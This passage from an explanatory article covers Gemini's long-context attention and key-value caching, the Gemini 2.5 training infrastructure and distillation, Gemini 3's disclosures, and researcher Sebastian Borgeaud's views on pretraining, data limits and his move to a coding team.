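Gemini 1.0 had a context window of about 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a standard window of 128,000 tokens and offered 1 million to a limited group of customers, which Google later extended to 2 million. A 1-million-token window can hold more than 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio or an hour of video. Pichai and Hassabis reported that the team had tested up to 10 million tokens in research. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro also had a 2-million-token window, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, faster 2.5 Flash launched with 1 million.

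Long contexts require a lot of computation because standard attention compares each token with every token before it. A context of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs to compare, so one 32 times as long has 1,024 times as many. There are about half a billion pairs at 32,000 tokens and 500 billion at a million. Computation in the feed-forward networks grows only in proportion to n, so attention takes up a larger share of the total as the context gets longer.

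Memory is another constraint. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Earlier keys and values do not change as the model writes, so the system stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token.

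In multi-query attention, which Gemini 1.0 used, each head still has its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. With 32 heads, this makes the cache 32 times smaller. Many newer models use a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. Qwen3.5 has 32 query heads and two sets of keys and values in each of its 15 standard attention layers. If each number takes up two bytes, the cache for a million tokens would be:

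| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 32 (one per head) | 492 gigabytes |
| 2 (Qwen3.5) | 31 gigabytes |
| 1 (multi-query attention) | 15 gigabytes |

Sharing keys and values does not reduce the number of token pairs. Qwen3.5 avoids most of the computation for these pairs because its other 45 layers instead summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Google has not disclosed how Gemini handles a million tokens, beyond crediting "a series of machine learning innovations" for 1.5 and new modelling advances for 2.5.

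A large window is useful only if the model can find and use what is in it. Pichai and Hassabis reported that 1.5 Pro found a single planted fact 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. The 2.5 team used harder tests. The LOFT questions require the model to find several pieces of information and combine them. MRCR-V2 asks it to reproduce one particular passage from a long conversation that contains eight similar ones. Google published these scores in June 2025:

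| Model | LOFT, up to 128,000 tokens | LOFT, 1 million tokens | MRCR-V2, up to 128,000 tokens | MRCR-V2, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.9% | 47.1% | 26.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.0% | 7.6% | 19.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.1% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 16.4% |

The 2.5 models did much better than 1.5 Pro, but every model did worse at a million tokens. On MRCR-V2, 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.0% to 16.4%, below that of the smaller 2.5 Flash. Pretraining may account for only part of the improvement over 1.5 Pro, because the 2.5 models also learned in post-training to reason at length before answering.

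The team trained the 2.5 models to perform competitively on video with 66 visual tokens per frame instead of 258. According to Google, this lets about three hours of video fit into a million tokens, up from one hour. The figures are consistent if the model receives one frame per second. A million tokens hold eleven hours of audio, or about 25 tokens per second, so a second of video with sound takes about 283 tokens at the old rate and 91 at the new one. At those rates, a million tokens cover 59 minutes and just over three hours, respectively.

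### Pretraining Gemini 2.5

The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models were Google's first to train on TPUv5p chips. As with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the team used several pods in more than one data centre, now with 8,960 chips per pod.

Hardware failures interrupted Gemini 2.5's training run several times an hour. Previously, the system had to wait ten minutes or more for healthy machines to replace the failed ones. For this run, it instead dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest, at about 97% of normal speed, until the group recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds. At three failures an hour, for example, cutting each delay from ten minutes to thirty seconds would reduce the lost time from 50% of the run to 2.5%.

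The team could also trace silent data corruption to a faulty chip within minutes, which had sometimes taken many hours in earlier large runs. The system now repeated any suspicious step immediately and compared the results from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault.

Google reported that the chips training Gemini 2.5 spent 93.4% of the time computing overall. This figure is probably not comparable with the 97% reported for Gemini 1.0, which was the share of time spent on useful new steps. The 2.5 figure includes repeated work, and about 4.5% of the steps were replays or rollbacks while the team debugged the model. Excluding those steps would lower the figure to about 89%. The 1.0 team did not specify how it counted such debugging, so it is unclear from these figures whether training became more or less efficient.

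Google disclosed less about the model and its data. Large transformers and MoE models can become unstable during training. The team said better stability had considerably improved the pretrained model, but did not explain how it achieved that stability. The training data ran to June 2024 for the 2.0 models and January 2025 for 2.5. The team added more code, from a wider range of sources, and improved its methods for filtering text and removing duplicates. To keep benchmark questions out of the data, it searched for passages with similar meaning as well as matching words.

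### Distillation

The team trained 2.5 Flash and the smaller 2.5 models by distillation, as it had done with the smaller 1.5 models. The larger model, called the teacher, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the smaller one learns to match it. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the smaller model's, the usual loss at each position is

−Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the vocabulary.

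In ordinary pretraining, p is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The teacher's probabilities contain more information, because they also show which other tokens were plausible.

Storing all these probabilities for a trillion training tokens would take 500 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. The Gemini team therefore used a k-sparse approximation, which keeps only k entries for each position and treats the rest as zero. Google has not published k. This still multiplied the amount of data to store and load by k, but the team judged the gain in quality to be worth the extra data. It did not publish a comparison with the same models trained without distillation.

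Borgeaud had contributed to distillation experiments for Gopher, but no source connects him to this work on Gemini. Google says more than 3,000 people were involved in developing Gemini, and the 2.5 report lists him as a contributor. The list is in random order and, unlike the 1.0 list, gives no job titles or roles, so it doesn't show what he worked on.

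## Gemini 3, Borgeaud's public statements and his move to coding models, late 2025 to 2026

Borgeaud helped lead the pretraining of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. A month later, in his first podcast interview, he described how the pretraining team worked and where he thought the field was heading. By April 2026, according to the technology news site The Information, he was leading a new team that aimed to make Gemini better at writing code.

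### What Google disclosed about Gemini 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer that accepts text, images, audio and video. Its context window is 1 million tokens, the same as 2.5 Pro's, and it can write up to 64,000 tokens in reply. Google presents the card as more informative than earlier ones, but it leaves out the main figures that the Gopher and Chinchilla papers had reported:

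| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | MoE transformer, trained on several kinds of data from the start | Total and active parameters, number and size of experts |
| Data | Kinds and sources of data, types of filtering | Number of training tokens, share of each source |
| Training | Google's TPU chips, JAX and Pathways software | TPU generation, number of chips, length of the run, compute |

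Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which implies a new pretraining run. Its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, the same as for Gemini 2.5's training data, so more recent text can't explain why it did better than 2.5. The team may still have changed the data mixture or found more material from before that date. Google credits part of the improvement to changes in the architecture but doesn't describe them. As in the 2.5 report, it cites Clark and colleagues' paper on routing, which Borgeaud co-wrote, as one of eight general references on MoE models.

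Gemini 3's pretraining data included web documents, code, images, audio and video. For training as a whole, Google DeepMind also lists commercially licensed data, material from Google's own business and workforce, and data from users of its products, subject to its terms and their privacy settings. The list also includes synthetic data, which is text and other data generated by AI. The list doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, so it doesn't prove that Google pretrained Gemini 3 on synthetic data.

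On the day Gemini 3 was released, Oriol Vinyals, who had helped set the technical direction of Gemini 1.0, attributed its success to better pretraining and better post-training. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, inferred from this and two other clues that Gemini 3 was much larger than its predecessor. According to Kellogg, Demis Hassabis had said that a new major version number indicates a roughly tenfold increase in scale. The testing company Artificial Analysis had also found that larger open models tend to answer more factual questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered a great many. These clues make a larger model plausible, but they don't establish its size, and a model can also learn more facts from better data or longer training.

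### The December 2025 interview

Matt Turck, an investor at the venture capital firm FirstMark, published his interview with Borgeaud on 18 December 2025. The show notes for The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025) introduce Borgeaud as "a pre-training lead for Gemini 3" and describe the 55-minute conversation as his first on a podcast. TeamDay quotes Borgeaud at length but misspells both men's names, so its quotations may not be exact.

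Borgeaud studied at Cambridge before he joined DeepMind. He moved away from reinforcement learning at DeepMind, in which a program learns by trial and error, because he wanted to work with real-world data. This led him to work on Gopher, and then on Chinchilla and RETRO.

Turck began with Vinyals's remark about better pretraining and post-training. Borgeaud credited a large team's many small improvements to the model, the data and the infrastructure, rather than a single breakthrough. Small gains can compound. If forty changes each made training 2% more efficient, training would become 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.2 times, as efficient. In practice, some changes would overlap or interfere with each other, so a team also has to test how well they combine.

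This is one reason Borgeaud said that the team was now building a system rather than a model, meaning the neural network and everything around it. According to TeamDay, he estimated that 150 to 200 people worked on pretraining every day, across data, the model, infrastructure and evaluation. He found coordinating them complicated, and thought it more important to help everyone make progress than to let a few people race ahead.

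The size of the team also affects what Borgeaud values in research. He described good researchers as "allergic to complexity". A team can cope with only so much complexity and research risk, so he would often choose a simpler version of an idea over the one that performed best. An improvement to one part of the model can make the rest harder to work with and slow everyone else's experiments. If the complicated version of a change improved the model by 3% and the simple one by 2%, the extra 1% would not justify delaying several other improvements.

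He applied the same thinking to how the team divides its time between fixing known weaknesses in the current model and exploring ideas that may help only later generations, such as new forms of attention for long contexts. He also discussed the hidden drawbacks of training one model on text, images and sound together, which creates more ways for a change to improve results on one kind of data and harm them on another.

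### Scale and the supply of data

Borgeaud expected larger models and more compute to keep bringing improvements, but thought that better architecture and data now mattered more than they used to. His main reason was that he saw the field moving into a data-limited regime, in which compute grows faster than the supply of useful new data. Developers had long behaved as if there would always be more text to train on.

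The loss formula from the Chinchilla paper can show how both parts of his view fit together. Suppose useful text runs out at 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. With the corrected values that Besiroglu and colleagues published, the best model for that much text has about 930 billion parameters and takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If a laboratory has more compute and uses each token only once, it can only make the model larger. That reduces the penalty for limited size, A/N^α, but the penalty for limited text, B/D^β, stays at 0.031. The two penalties together are:

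| Training compute | With unlimited text | With 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 10 times as much | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| 100 times as much | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.019 | 0.034 |

The shortage of text hardly matters at ten times the compute, but at a thousand times it causes nearly all of the remaining penalty, and a larger model would barely reduce that. A better architecture might help. If it let the model learn as much from one token as it previously did from two, the penalty for limited text would fall by 22%, to 0.024. These numbers are only an illustration, since the formula comes from much smaller models trained on text alone. Developers can also train on the same text several times, although each repetition teaches the model less.

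RETRO, an early attempt to get more out of data through architecture, let a model look up text as well as learn from it. In the interview, Borgeaud compared this approach with giving a finished model a search tool and with putting the relevant documents into a long context window. All three are also relevant to another problem he discussed, continual learning, which is how a model can take in new knowledge after its training has ended. A search tool can supply recent news without changing the model, while new training methods might one day let the model itself keep learning.

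Borgeaud urged caution about using synthetic data to make up for the shortage. A model's output contains its own mistakes, and a new model trained on that output may learn them. Rare information can also disappear. If one passage in a thousand mentions some fact, and a model writes a thousand passages that mention it at the same average rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them will include it. A later model trained only on those passages could not learn the fact, and more facts can disappear if developers repeat the process. Synthetic data is safer when someone can check it, such as a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. Borgeaud would not go into detail about reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers.

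Google's later models give some evidence on his claim about scale. In July 2026, Google described the Gemini 4 run as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". In October, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend on its internal index of model capabilities, and credited this to more compute and greater organisational investment. Increasing scale was still improving Google's models ten months after the interview, as Borgeaud had expected. It is harder to tell whether architecture and data had become relatively more important, because Google did not separate the effect of the additional compute from that of the organisational investment, some of which may have gone into the kind of work he described.

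### Why pretrained models are hard to evaluate

Borgeaud considered evaluation one of the hardest parts of pretraining. It isn't practical to try every idea on a full-sized model, so teams test most of them on small ones. These tests have to predict what will help a much larger model and what will still help after post-training, because nobody uses the pretrained model in its original form. An idea can look good in a small pretrained model but fail at larger scale or after post-training. Tests can also make a useful idea look unpromising, as Clark and colleagues' experiments did with mixture-of-experts for very large models.

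Public benchmarks are also vulnerable to contamination, as the Gemini 1.0 team had demonstrated with HellaSwag. Borgeaud's answer was to build internal tests and keep them out of the training data, but outsiders cannot check the results.

According to TeamDay, he also had a less formal measure of progress. He noticed that his colleagues were spending more and more time using Gemini for their own work, and that each new generation could help with tasks the previous one could not. Such use is difficult to fake, because researchers soon give up on a tool that wastes their time. But the measure is imprecise, because people may also use a model more when it becomes faster or when their employer encourages it.

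### Alignment and AI research

Borgeaud spoke about alignment, the problem of getting a model to behave as its developers intend, for about one minute of the interview (42:28 to 43:32 in The MAD Podcast's chapter list). He mainly argued that developers should not simply remove everything harmful from the training data, because a model has to encounter some harmful material to recognise it and avoid producing it. The exchange was too brief to set out a general view of AI safety.

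Google's published safety measures for Gemini 3 are compatible with what he said. Google DeepMind filtered out some harmful material, including pornographic and violent content. It also lists "conditional pre-training" among its measures but doesn't explain its version of the method. Researchers generally use the term for training in which developers attach a label to each passage, such as "toxic" or "harmless". The model learns what both kinds of text look like and which label goes with each. Developers can then supply the "harmless" label when people use the model.

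Borgeaud spoke briefly about AI's role in research. The show notes summarize his view as "faster, not automated". He said much of a researcher's day goes into starting experiments, monitoring them and collecting the results. He expected AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves, to speed up this work considerably over the next year, giving people more time for what he called the interesting part, forming hypotheses and designing new experiments.

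Google's own tests at the time gave similar results. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind tested it on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. The model did better than the 2.5 models, especially on two of the tasks. One of these, which involves using small training runs to predict the best design for a larger one, is close to Borgeaud's field. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score was still well below the level at which Google would have issued an internal alert about AI speeding up AI research.

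### The coding team

In April 2026, The Information reported that Borgeaud was leading a new team at Google DeepMind to improve Gemini's coding. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, were also involved. According to coverage of the move, Borgeaud had previously run pretraining.

Models learn to code in both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns programming languages and common ways of solving problems from a large amount of existing code. In post-training, it can practise on tasks that a computer can check. The model edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward the attempts that pass.

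Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in pretraining. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who worked on early Gemini models and later joined the AI company Reflection, argued in an interview with TWIML AI that post-training is not enough. Chowdhery said that predicting the next token is a limited way to prepare a model for long, multi-step tasks, and proposed changing the attention mechanism, the training data and the loss. On that view, someone with a background in pretraining would be a natural choice to lead a coding team, but The Information's report does not establish that Google chose Borgeaud for this reason.

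Brin wanted more than a better product for programmers. He linked coding to AI that improves itself. He argued that because AI researchers test nearly all their ideas by writing and running programs, a model that codes well could help build its successor, which might then be even better at that work. This goes further than Borgeaud had in December, when he said he expected people to keep choosing the hypotheses and designing the experiments.

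The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster research can go. Suppose mechanical tasks take 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes them five times as fast. The project then takes 52% as long as before, 12% for the mechanical tasks and 40% for the rest, so it goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if the mechanical tasks took no time, it would go only 2.5 times as fast. Large experiments also have to wait for chips, however quickly someone writes the code.

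By October 2026, six months after the first reports of the coding team, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. The lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and Google had seen little sign of the feedback loop that Brin hoped for. These figures are for the whole lab, so they don't measure how well Borgeaud's team had done.

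The April coverage also made Borgeaud's earlier job sound more exclusive than it was. The show notes had called him "a pre-training lead", a title several people could use. In June 2026, Vlad Feinberg was using a similar title, as a Gemini pretraining head. Feinberg was not necessarily Borgeaud's successor, since their roles may have overlapped or covered different parts of the work. It is also unclear from the April report whether Borgeaud was still leading the coding team in December 2026.
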